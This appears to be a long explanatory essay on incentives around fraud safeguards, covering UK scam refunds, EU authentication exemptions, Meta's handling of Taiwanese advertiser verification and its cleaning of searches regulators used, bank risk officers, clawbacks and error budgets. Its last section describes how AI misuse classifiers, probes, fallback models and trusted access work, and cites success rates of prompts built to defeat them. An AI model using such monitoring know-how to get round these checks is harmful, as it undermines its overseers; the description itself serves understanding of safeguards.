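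Disputes are an imperfect measure of fraud. Some customers dispute payments they did make, and a merchant can lower its dispute ratio by refunding complaining customers before they go to their bank.

### Britain's refunds for tricked customers

Chargebacks don't protect someone who sends a bank transfer to a scammer. British banks used to refund some of these victims under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator has required them to refund most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank usually has five business days to pay, and can recover half the money from the bank that received the transfer. The victim's bank can deduct up to £100, and can refuse customers who took part in the fraud or were grossly negligent. Vulnerable customers have more protection.

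Making the receiving bank bear half the loss matters because it gave the scammer an account and previously had little to lose by doing so. But half may not be enough. Suppose a receiving bank could prevent a £1,000 scam by spending £600 on checks. The checks would prevent a loss larger than their cost, but the bank would save only £500, so it would lose money by running them. If it bore the whole loss, it would pay for the checks, but the sending bank would then have less reason to warn its own customer.

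Banks have refunded a larger share of scam losses under the rule. The regulator reported that banks returned 88% of the money lost in scams covered by the rule during its first nine months, to June 2025, compared with about two-thirds at the largest banking groups in 2023. It's less clear whether banks prevented more scams. UK Finance, the industry's trade association, reported that the number of these scams fell by 8% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while the amount lost rose by 12%. Both figures might have been worse without the rule, but there is no comparison group to test this.

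Social media platforms pay nothing under the British rule. Yet a British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment scam losses in 2023, according to Reuters articles republished by The Pulitzer Prizes. In March 2026 the government set out a strategy that would shift more responsibility onto technology companies, among others. The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads* reports that critics found no substantial new obligations in the strategy.

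### Europe's reward for low fraud

European rules let a payment provider skip strong customer authentication on payments it judges low-risk, but only while its own fraud rate stays low enough.

| Provider's fraud rate | Largest card payment that can skip authentication |
|---|---|
| 0.13% or less | €100 |
| 0.06% or less | €250 |
| 0.01% or less | €500 |

The rate is the value of fraudulent remote card payments over a quarter, divided by the value of all remote card payments. It includes authenticated payments, and fraud counts even if the money is later recovered. A provider that exceeds its limit for two quarters in a row must stop using the exemption until its rate has been back under the limit for a quarter.

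For example, suppose 100,000 honest customers each try to buy an €80 coat, and the extra authentication step drives away 5% of those who face it. One provider, with a fraud rate of 0.05%, exempts the 80,000 payments it considers safest and loses 1,000 of the other 20,000 customers, so shops make 99,000 sales. A second provider's fraud rate of 0.14% is too high for the exemption, so it authenticates everyone and shops make 95,000 sales.

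If shops earn €30 on each coat, the extra 4,000 sales bring them €120,000. The difference in fraud on €8 million of payments is only €7,200. Lower fraud is worth nearly 17 times as much in extra sales as in avoided losses. The growth team at the second provider now has a strong reason to help the risk team, because reducing fraud is the way to remove the extra step.

The rule also limits how freely a provider can use the exemption. Suppose a provider authenticates half its payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.04%, and exempts the other half, with a fraud rate of 0.08%. Its overall rate is then 0.06%, which is the limit for payments up to €250. Exempting riskier payments would push the overall rate over that limit.

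But the reward comes in steps, so a provider that cuts its fraud rate from 0.05% to 0.02% gains no new exemption and may stop improving once it's comfortably below a limit. A careful shop can also lose the exemption because of fraud at its provider's other customers.

### Taiwan threatens a fine for every ad

The payment rules don't charge the platform where a scammer found the victim, but Taiwan has regulated platforms directly. In 2023, after a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, it ordered them to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. According to a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, republished in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta asked for more time and got it, but regulators weren't satisfied with its progress. In 2024 they told major platforms to verify every advertiser. Meta's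 staff wrote that regulators would fine the company $180,000 for each unverified scam ad it ran.

Meta's staff calculated that these fines would exceed the company's total profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

Fines of $180,000 each on 29 ads a day would have equalled all of Meta's ad sales in Taiwan, about $1.9 billion a year. Meta's own figures imply that total, since it had calculated that about 18% of its advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products. The fine also changes the result of the threshold formula. For the invented platform that banned at 95%, even a 1% chance of the fine raises the cost of a miss from $100 to $1,900, the same as the cost of a wrongful ban, and lowers the threshold to 50%. But a platform could avoid the fine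 by verifying a scammer's identity, even if it failed to recognise the scam, so the law gave Meta a stronger reason to check identities than to improve its fraud detection.

The fines Taiwan has imposed are much smaller. The law, the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, took effect on 31 July 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). By spring 2025 the police were criticising the Ministry of Digital Affairs for not having penalised Meta, Taiwan News reported. The ministry issued the first fines that May. They were NT$500,000 (about $16,600) each, for two ads whose backers Meta had failed to disclose (Taipei Times, 2025). At the end of June the ministry fined Meta another NT$15 million over 23 cases, or about $21,800 per case (Taipei Times, 2025). An August fine of NT$2.5 million was for leaving false ads up more than 24 hours after the Taipei city government had reported them (Taipei Times,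 2025).

The ministry puts total fines for 2025 at about $590,000. Before the law, Meta earned more than that in a day from rule-breaking ads in Taiwan. These fines were for failing to disclose advertisers or remove ads, so we can't infer from them how large a fine for failing to verify advertisers would have been. But the threat of penalties evidently changed Meta's behaviour more than the fines themselves did.

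### Why 29% and 96% can both be right

Taiwan's law is a useful natural experiment because it required Meta to introduce verification where the company hadn't planned to. Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately cut scam ads by as much as 29% in the markets that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan's digital ministry reported much larger declines of 96% for investment scam ads and 94% for ads impersonating someone.

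The ministry's figures cover the two types of scam that most worried regulators, over about a year. They also reflect measures other than verification, since Taiwan built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens could report fraudulent ads, and worked with companies to detect scams. Meta's figure, by contrast, measures the immediate effect of verification on scam ads in general.

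The figures could be consistent even if they were measured on the same day. For example, if investment scams made up 25% of all scam ads and impersonation scams another 5%, falls of 96% and 94% respectively would reduce the total by 28.7%, provided nothing else changed. Nobody has published the real shares, so this is only a possibility.

A decline of about 29% is also roughly what we might expect from verification alone. One Meta analysis found that unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as verified ones. If that ratio applies to each dollar spent, and verified advertisers bring in 55% of revenue, as they did across Meta in 2024, then shifting all spending to verified advertisers would reduce problematic advertising by 31%. The remaining 69% would come from verified advertisers, so a decline of 96% would require something besides identity checks.

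Verified advertisers can also be fake. Propellerfish, a consultancy that studied the Chinese ad market for Meta, found that people there used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for any.

Counting victims would be a better test than counting ads. KOCPC (2026), a Taiwanese website, cites police figures showing 43% fewer reported cases of phone and online fraud in July 2026 than in August 2024, and 71% lower losses. If those figures are right, the average loss per case roughly halved. The drop is encouraging, but the figures compare only two months and include fraud that had nothing to do with Meta.

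Scammers are still trying to run ads on Meta's platforms in Taiwan. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (2026) says that Meta removed 10.9 million scam ads there between March 2024 and mid-July 2026. Meta removed about 3.1 million of these in 2026, or roughly 480,000 a month, compared with 355,000 a month before that. Meta may be catching more scam ads, or scammers may be trying to run more.

### The ads that moved to other countries

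Many scammers advertise in several countries at once. When Meta stopped an unverified advertiser from reaching users in Taiwan, the company's system showed the same ads more often to users elsewhere. According to a March 2025 document, revenue "was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries," and "[t]his would go for harm as well."

Suppose scam ads get 100 views a day in Taiwan and 100 in a neighbouring country. Verification cuts Taiwan's views to 71, and Meta's system moves 20 of the lost views to the neighbour. Taiwan's government can accurately report a 29% fall, although total views across the two countries have fallen only from 200 to 191. A researcher using the neighbour as a comparison group would get an even more misleading figure, because Taiwan's 71 views are 41% below the neighbour's 120.

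The documents don't give the actual share of views that moved, but Meta recovered much of the lost revenue through this rerouting, which helps explain why a law that looked so threatening cost it little. Staff concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally" or Meta would mostly be relocating scams. They prepared a similar briefing for Mark Zuckerberg, warning that regulators in the countries receiving the extra scams might crack down too. Reuters couldn't establish whether Zuckerberg saw it, and Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said he couldn't either.

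### What verifying everyone would cost Meta

Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking those who remained unverified could cost it up to 4.8% of its revenue. That upper figure is 32 times the share allowed by the revenue guardrail, and equals $7.9 billion a year at 2024 revenue. It's unclear how much of the lost revenue would come from scammers and how much from honest small businesses that skipped the paperwork.

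According to the documents, Meta was technically able to introduce universal verification in any country where it operates in less than six weeks. A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta a price of at least $20 per advertiser, which was too much according to one document. A Meta spokesperson said that Meta turned the vendor down because its process took too long, regardless of cost. Managers also worried that if Meta verified everybody, fewer businesses might pay for a programme that provides a verified badge and customer support for up to $349.99 a month.

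Meta considered acting before lawmakers did. A November 2024 strategy document proposed announcing a goal of verifying all advertisers, partly "to better negotiate with lawmakers", and said Meta could then "set our own definitions of verification". Staff planned the announcement for the first half of 2025, postponed it and then cancelled it. One document recorded that leadership had changed its mind but gave no reason.

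Meta instead took what the documents call a "reactive only" stance. It would resist regulation and verify all advertisers only where the law required it. An internal playbook described how to gain time. About a year before an expected rule, Meta would offer regulators a voluntary scheme and ask them to see how it worked. Six months later, it would require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If the government still made verification compulsory for everyone, staff would keep asking for an extension.

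Stone disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation. He called verification "not a silver bullet" and said it works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". The Taiwanese figures partly support him, since verified advertisers still broke the rules fairly often. But Meta's staff had written that identity checks were "commonly understood to be effective", and a tool that removes up to 29% of scam ads at once seems well worth having.

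Hong Kong is an example of this stance. Financial regulators there had considered forcing platforms to verify financial advertisers. Meta's staff instead helped them draft a voluntary charter, which Google also signed. In July 2025, a Meta lobbyist told colleagues that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments". The regulators told Reuters that verification is one of many ways to protect investors, and that those involved with the charter had no power to require verification. Google said it joined voluntarily because it thought the charter would benefit customers.

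Google's record weakens the argument that universal verification is impractical. It announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify all its advertisers, and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90%. In April 2025 an internal Meta review of forums where fraudsters discuss their work concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google. The review didn't give reasons, so we don't know whether verification explains the difference.

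Liability for victims' losses would change Meta's calculation. One internal analysis estimated that such rules in Europe and Britain could cost the company up to $9.3 billion. Universal verification might cost about as much, $9.9 billion in its first year, if Meta's upper estimate of lost revenue is right. Waiting was cheaper as long as liability was only a possibility. In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a limited form of this liability, in which a platform that ignores a report of fraudulent content would have to compensate payment companies that have refunded the victims.

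### Cleaning the searches that regulators used

A rule that depends on how much fraud a platform allows needs a measure the platform can't easily influence. Japan lacked such a measure in 2024, when its regulators were upset about scam ads and Meta feared they would make verification compulsory. Meta learned that the regulators were judging its progress by searching the Ad Library, a public database of ads on its platforms.

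Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for most. They ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent from the library and from Facebook and Instagram. According to the documents, the aim was to make problem ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". By the end, staff went four days in a row without finding a scam ad. A legislator from the governing party told the local press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan didn't introduce the rule. We don't know whether the cleaner search results were the reason, and the ministry in charge declined to comment.

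Stone said this was not misleading, because Meta had also removed the ads from its platforms, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. Sandeep Abraham, a former fraud investigator at Meta, called the practice "regulatory theater". The deletions did protect some users. But suppose there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches return 500 of them. If Meta deletes those 500, the same searches return none, while 95% of the scam ads are still running.

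Meta then did the same in other countries, using keyword lists "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". It also made the library show only active ads by default, which hid the scams it had already removed, and had its systems recheck any ad that appeared in a new search. Rechecking is a sensible safeguard, but it gives the ads people search for an extra check that other ads don't get. A regulator would therefore learn more from a random sample of all ads, or from complaints by victims.

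### Meta's new target and Europe's findings

Meta has since moved towards wider verification. Hyde-Carter's *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand* (2025), posted on Meta's developer site in October, announced that advertisers who reach Thai users and meet Meta's risk criteria would have to verify who pays for and benefits from their ads. In March 2026, Meta set a worldwide target in *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. Meta said the remaining 10% would come from low-risk businesses such as "your local ice cream shop".

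That is a big change from verifying everyone only where the law requires it. Even so, 10% of Meta's 2025 revenue is about $20 billion, so Meta could still run a lot of scam ads if it misjudges which advertisers are low-risk. When The Record asked why it hadn't aimed for 100%, Meta said verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach".

Progress is hard to judge from outside. In November, Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) quoted Sezen Yeşil, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, as saying that 50% of its advertisers were verified. It isn't clear whether she meant worldwide or only in Turkey. The 50% is also a share of advertisers, whereas the March target is a share of revenue, so Meta could reach the target while leaving a very large number of small advertisers unverified.

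Governments are still adding pressure. In the United States, two senators introduced a bill in February that would require social media companies to take "reasonable steps" to verify advertisers. On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect its users from scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It said the risk had remained largely unchanged through the company's first four annual risk assessments, and named advertiser verification as one possible remedy. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to its use of verification and to the scam ads and accounts it had removed (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

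If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on 2025 revenue. Meta's own upper estimates imply that verifying every advertiser would cost, coincidentally, about the same in the first year. The fine could be smaller and might come years from now or not at all, while the cost of verification starts immediately. But Meta could satisfy a European order for much less by verifying only advertisers who want to reach Europeans. Some of the blocked ads would then presumably go to users elsewhere, as they did when Taiwan changed its law.

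## Authority, pay and measurement inside the firm

Fines and fees change what a safeguard is worth to a company, but someone inside still needs the authority to keep it when the growth team wants to remove it. Suppose the risk manager at Ana's payment app thinks dropping the selfie check is a mistake. If she reports to the head of growth, who also decides her bonus, she can object once or twice and then has to accept the launch. If she instead reports to the chief executive and can block the launch herself, the head of growth has to persuade her.

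### An index of risk officers' power

The best evidence on whether this matters comes from banks, which have to describe their management in public filings. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) used the filings of 72 listed American banks to collect six facts about each bank in each year from 1994 to 2009.

| Ingredient of the index | Average across banks and years |
|---|---|
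| The bank has a chief risk officer | 81% |
| The risk officer ranks as an executive | 40% |
| The risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 21% |
| The risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's | 31% |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 31% |
| The risk committee meets more often than average | 44% |

The study combined the six items using principal component analysis, which gives more weight to items that tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers didn't have to choose the weights themselves. The pay figure is partly a guess because companies publish pay only for their five top earners. The study assumed that any risk officer outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth.

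Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank, it was 4.7%.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% lower tail risk. For 1995 to 2010, the estimated reduction ranges from 5% to 13%, a modest difference that would turn the average bank's 4.7% fall into one of between 4.1% and 4.4%.

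Higher-scoring banks also had better share returns during the crisis, but not in ordinary years. In those ordinary years, a chief executive couldn't have used the share price to justify an expensive risk department.

However, cautious banks may both appoint strong risk officers and lend carefully, in which case the officers might contribute nothing. The study gives some reason to worry about this, because banks' habits seem to change little after a bad year. Banks with high tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management than other banks in the following decade, and they didn't strengthen it any faster.

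Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this problem in two main ways. They compared each bank with itself in other years, which removes any permanent difference in caution, and the link with lower tail risk remained. They also predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, since those banks' decisions shouldn't reflect this bank's attitude to risk. The link held again, though banks of similar size may have had other things in common besides their risk management. They accept that causation and banks' own choices are "very difficult to empirically distinguish".

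It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from the risk officer. In the study's separate analysis of each component, the quality of the board's oversight explained more of the results for bad loans and tail risk during the crisis than the officer's relative pay did. So the study is better evidence for strong risk management in general than for giving one person a veto.

### Wells Fargo's risk officers

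Wells Fargo had a chief risk officer from 2010, but the position carried little power over the retail bank, where the trouble was. The retail bank set yearly targets for selling accounts and cards, and its leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Under this pressure, some branch staff sold customers accounts they didn't need or opened accounts without their permission. Wells Fargo fired about 5,300 employees for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016.

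According to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), commissioned by the board's independent directors, the retail bank already tracked the share of new checking and savings accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. This share, a useful warning sign, fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. But an empty account still counted as a sale, just as a fraudster's spare accounts counted towards Cash App's user numbers.

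The retail bank's own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt, who was responsible for the sales goals. The chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, couldn't order either of them to change anything. He could only persuade them or take the matter to the chief executive and the board.

In September 2012 Loughlin had the retail bank explain to a committee of senior managers whether its sales goals led to poor-quality sales, and he was unhappy with the answers. Later that month he spoke to a group of regional managers. Tolstedt then told their boss to stop talking to Loughlin, according to the investigation. In October the retail bank's head of planning sent Loughlin a remark by the investor Charlie Munger that high goals "increase the percentage of cheating". Loughlin suggested revenue targets instead, but the sales goals stayed until 2016.

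By early 2015 Loughlin believed that the retail bank was fixing the problem. In February the bank's report to its directors lowered the risk rating from "high" to "medium". The Los Angeles city attorney sued in May. Loughlin had depended on Russ Anderson for much of his information, just as NASA's senior reviewers depended on the project groups. His authority was too weak, but a veto wouldn't have helped in February 2015, because he thought things were going well.

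Russ Anderson disputes that the bank was unusual. She told American Banker (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*) that 5,300 firings over five years came to less than one per branch per year, and that Wells Fargo was sometimes better than its competitors at finding misconduct. The bank had about 6,000 branches, so her arithmetic is right, but the figure includes only the people the bank caught. In January 2025 the OCC (2025), the federal regulator of national banks, found that she had failed to challenge the incentive scheme and had played down the misconduct. It imposed a $10 million penalty, which she appealed. The final settlement came on 22 October, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). She paid nothing, and the OCC lifted her ban from banking but still said its case was justified.

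The board's investigation has weaknesses too, because the directors were examining a failure that had happened on their watch, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed on her lawyers' advice. The directors did blame themselves for centralising risk management too slowly. According to the investigation, managers had liked the old decentralised structure because they thought it had helped Wells Fargo get through the 2008 crisis "relatively unscathed". The managers may have been right, because a business line that makes bad loans suffers the losses itself, which gives its own risk staff a reason to object. They have less reason to object to unwanted checking accounts, which mostly hurt the customer.

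In 2016 Wells Fargo moved 4,100 risk employees from its business lines to its central risk department and announced that it would end product sales goals. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the company from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until its governance improved (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018). Wells Fargo could still take deposits and make loans. The order also required "separate and independent reporting lines" (Orrick, *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth*, 2018).

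The repairs took more than seven years. The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap in June 2025, after outside reviewers and its own staff had examined the changes, and the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026. Neither announcement includes figures on misconduct, so the evidence that Wells Fargo changed its structure is stronger than the evidence that customers were safer.

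### Bonuses that can be taken back

A bonus paid in December can't reflect fraud discovered the following summer. Since the financial crisis, many regulators have required banks to defer part of senior employees' bonuses for several years. If losses or misconduct emerge, the bank can cancel the unpaid part (malus) or demand the return of money already paid (clawback).

Suppose a manager at Ana's app will get a $30,000 bonus for reaching a conversion target and can reach it only by loosening a check. The company pays $12,000 immediately and holds back $18,000, which the manager forfeits if fraud jumps. If there is a 50% chance that fraud jumps, a manager who thinks only about pay still expects to gain $12,000 + 0.5 × $18,000, or $21,000, by loosening the check. Taking back a bonus can at most reduce the reward for a bad decision to zero, so the company has to put other pay at risk to make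 the decision costly. If it could also cancel $100,000 held back from earlier years if fraud jumped, the manager would lose an average of $29,000 by loosening the check.

A laboratory experiment found that forfeitable bonuses can make people more careful. *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) reports that participants picked investments for an imaginary bank. Some earned a bonus in proportion to the return, while others earned the same kind of bonus but would lose it if the investment failed in the next period. The second group chose fewer high-risk investments. But when the researchers paid bonuses only to people who reached a high target, both groups took more risk, and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. The stakes were small, but the result is discouraging for any bank that combines clawback with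 sales goals most of its regions aren't expected to meet comfortably.

Evidence from real companies is mildly encouraging. Britain introduced a pay code for banks in 2010. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, found that British banks' contribution to risk in the financial system rose less afterwards than that of other British companies. Banks also faced other new rules in those years, so the pay code may not explain the whole difference. Babenko, Bennett and colleagues (2023) found that companies with clawback provisions had steadier share prices and more conservative investment and financial policies. As with risk officers, cautious companies may be more likely to adopt clawback provisions, though the result held up under several methods meant to account for this.

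Banks can also change the rest of the pay package, as Tanaka and Thanassoulis (2017) predicted on theoretical grounds. In 2016 Britain lengthened the minimum deferral period for some senior bankers from three years to five or seven. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) compared these bankers with colleagues at the same six banks who weren't covered by the change. The affected bankers' total pay rose more, though the data couldn't rule out that promotions explained some of the rise. The banks also nearly halved the small share of these bankers' bonuses that they had been deferring beyond the legal minimum. In a theoretical model, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) found that moderate deferral rules can improve risk management but strict ones backfire.

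Longer waits may also make the threat of losing a bonus feel more remote, as in the Indian experiment, where a three-month delay weakened the effect of penalties on loan officers.

The power to take back pay has little effect if nobody uses it. In early 2015 Loughlin reviewed whether the retail bank's leaders should lose pay over sales practices and decided, in what he considered a close call, that they shouldn't. After the scandal became public, the board took back or cancelled more than $180 million of senior executives' pay, including about $69 million from John Stumpf, the chief executive. Any executive watching would have learned that the bank punished its leaders much more severely after a public scandal than after a warning.

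The FSB, an international body of financial regulators, said that poor risk management and board oversight were among the root causes of the 2023 bank failures, and concluded that pay should encourage prudent risk-taking. Yet Britain has since loosened its bonus rules. The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025) reports that regulators cut the longest wait for a full bonus from eight years to four, partly to make Britain more competitive. They argued that four years is enough time to spot problems, and that the old rules had pushed banks towards higher fixed pay, which is harder to take back. That fits what banks did in 2016, but the change also moves Britain closer to its rivals' looser standard.

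### Google's error budget

Software companies face a milder form of the same conflict between growth and safety. Developers want to launch new features, while the engineers who keep a service running know that launches cause breakdowns. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes a fixed rule for settling this conflict, called an error budget.

The team first agrees on a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over four weeks. If the service handles 10 million requests in that time, the budget is 10,000 failures. An automatic monitoring system counts them. Developers can launch what they like while budget remains, but a release that causes 7,000 failures leaves only 3,000 for everything else. A sample policy in Google's follow-up book, *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), halts all releases except urgent fixes and security fixes once the budget is gone,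 until the service is meeting its target again.

The rule works partly because it gives developers their own reason to be careful. They lose launches if they break things, so the reliability engineers don't have to win an argument about every release.

A payment app could set a similar budget for fraud. For example, once confirmed losses in a month, including customers' losses, reached $200,000, no team could launch a change that loosened a fraud check. Meta's revenue guardrail works in almost the opposite way.

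| | Budget for harm | Budget for lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| What uses it up | Fraud that gets through | Revenue lost by blocking advertisers |
| Who stops when it runs out | Teams launching products | The team blocking fraud |
| What happens if fraud attempts double | Launches stop sooner | Blocking stops sooner |

A budget for harm would also catch small rises in fraud that each get past a veto on A/B tests, because they would all count toward the same total. Europe's payment rules already do something similar when they withdraw the exemption from strong authentication.

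Fraud is harder to count than failed requests, though. Google's monitoring records a failure within seconds, whereas a chargeback can take weeks, so the app might stop launches a month after the damage began. A company could also stay within its fraud budget by rejecting victims' claims. And Google encourages developers to use whatever budget remains. That makes sense for failed page loads, since users can try again, but a company that treated its remaining $50,000 of fraud as room for a risky launch would be risking its customers' money.

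An error budget can also have room left while the system contains a serious fault. In June 2025 a large part of Google's cloud service went down around the world. In its incident report, Google traced the failure to code it had added two weeks earlier, which lacked proper error handling but did no harm until a policy change triggered it. Google then froze changes to that system, as an error budget would require, but such a rule takes effect only after something has failed.

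### Acting before anyone required it

Google began verifying political advertisers in 2018, while the US Congress was considering stricter rules for political ads after Russian interference in the 2016 election. In April 2020 Google announced that it would extend identity checks to all advertisers, starting in the United States, and expected this to take several years. Advertisers had 30 days to submit their documents, and Google would stop the ads of those who did not complete verification.

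Google's advertiser verification programme started under political pressure but went well beyond what any law then required. Google accepted that verification would inconvenience every honest advertiser, which Meta was still resisting in 2024. Google hasn't published a comparison showing how much fraud the programme prevented.

Verification also failed in individual cases. In October 2023 Ars Technica reported that a Google ad for the password manager KeePass led to a convincing fake site that distributed malware. Google had verified the advertiser's identity.

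PayPal had a more urgent reason to act, because in 2000 it usually had to cover the chargeback when someone used a stolen card on the service. In *Zero to One* (2014), co-founder Peter Thiel recalls that another founder, Max Levchin, assembled a team of mathematicians to write software that cancelled suspicious payments automatically. Thieves adapted within hours, so the team built a system named Igor, in which software picked out the most suspicious payments and people made the final decision. Thiel credits Igor with helping PayPal reach its first quarterly profit in early 2002.

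This example shows well what a company will do when fraud threatens its survival, but it comes from a founder's account of his own success. Thiel says PayPal was losing more than $10 million a month to card fraud in mid-2000. PayPal's prospectus for its 2002 share sale lists $5.7 million in chargebacks from a major fraud episode over the four months from July to October 2000. Thiel may have been counting other losses, but the gap is large. There is also survivorship bias, because founders whose payment companies built similar teams and still went bankrupt are less likely to have written books about it.

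### Which arrangements lasted

The Federal Reserve's cap on Wells Fargo has the best record of surviving changes in leadership. It stayed in place for six years after Stumpf's successor, Tim Sloan, left in 2019 and Charles Scharf took over. Neither Sloan nor Scharf could remove it without satisfying the regulator. By contrast, Meta's China team reported to the leaders whose revenue it was reducing, and it lasted only months despite halving the share of banned ads.

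Google kept its advertiser verification programme when its advertising revenue fell by almost 4% year on year in the last quarter of 2022, and in March 2023 it opened a public database of verified advertisers' ads. But Sundar Pichai has run Google since before the company announced the programme in 2020, so nobody knows whether a new chief executive would keep it.

Deferred pay has mostly been tested by political pressure. The law required banks to defer pay, so they couldn't stop after a bad quarter, but regulators could shorten the deferral period, and Britain's did. The statistical evidence is strongest for powerful risk officers, though the study of American banks doesn't track what happened to those officers when a new chief executive arrived.

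The case for error budgets rests mainly on accounts from engineers who use them. Google's two books explain how to stop launches, but they don't report how often teams did so or how often an executive overruled them to meet a deadline.

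## How AI companies loosen and tighten misuse filters

Suppose a programmer at Ana's payment app discovers that customers can reset one another's passwords. She pastes the code into an AI model and asks how someone could exploit the flaw, because she needs to know what to fix. A thief who had stolen the code would ask the same question. Like a card processor deciding whether to block a suspicious payment, the company that runs the model helps criminals if it blocks too little and drives away honest customers if it blocks too much.

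### Classifier, fallback and trusted access

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses misuse classifiers to decide what to block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a two-step check. A detector called a probe, which takes little compute, monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags conversations related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then reads the flagged conversations, and the results from both steps determine whether to block.

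A blocked request usually falls back to a Claude model that is less capable at hacking or biology, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Customers can also apply for trusted access. If Anthropic approves their identity and purpose, they can use Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that refusing an honest request costs the company $1 in lost business and answering a harmful one costs $10,000 on average. By the threshold formula, the company should block any request with more than about a 0.01% chance of being harmful. If a fallback answer satisfies most customers and cuts the cost of refusing an honest request to 10 cents, the threshold drops to 0.001%, so the company can be much more cautious. Trusted access changes the probability of harm instead of the threshold. The password question might have a 0.1% chance of coming from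 a criminal when anyone can ask it, but only a 0.0005% chance when it comes from a bank's verified security team.

The company still loses customers over false positives, as a shop does over declined payments. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Customers who already use a router can presumably switch to a competitor's model very easily.

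A fallback can also affect later answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text that somebody else wrote can trigger them. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for requests it blocks before giving any answer, which it says disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It also says its false positive rates are lowest in these categories, but it still charges biologists whose requests it blocks by mistake.

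### Cheaper filters and wider coverage

Better classifiers now provide this protection with less computing power and fewer refusals of ordinary requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They trained it on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about allowed and forbidden content. In an automated test with prompts designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, but the model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, and Anthropic put the extra computing power at about 1%.

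Much of the saving comes from running the compute-heavy classifier on only a few conversations. Suppose it needs 25% as much computing power as the answer itself. If a probe that needs 0.5% checks every request and sends 2% of them to the classifier, the total is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1%. A harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the better classifier, so the probe's threshold for flagging has to be low.

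The fall in refusals matters because harmful requests are rare. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, a filter with a false positive rate of 0.38% blocks about 3,800 harmless ones, while a filter with a rate of 0.05% blocks about 500. Even if the second filter catches all 10 harmful requests, about 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

These rates are per request. At 0.05%, a coding session with 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one false positive, if the errors are independent. A company can make its classifier look better or worse by choosing whether to publish the rate per request or per session.

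Anthropic used some of the improvement to block more subjects. Its earlier classifiers covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it extended them to most requests about biology and chemistry, and to hacking more broadly. It said it was no longer sure the narrow filter was enough, because models had become better at practical scientific work and well-resourced attackers might try to use them.

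### Fable 5's launch and the hidden filter

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic said it had made them stricter than ideal to release the model sooner, and planned to reduce false positives afterwards.

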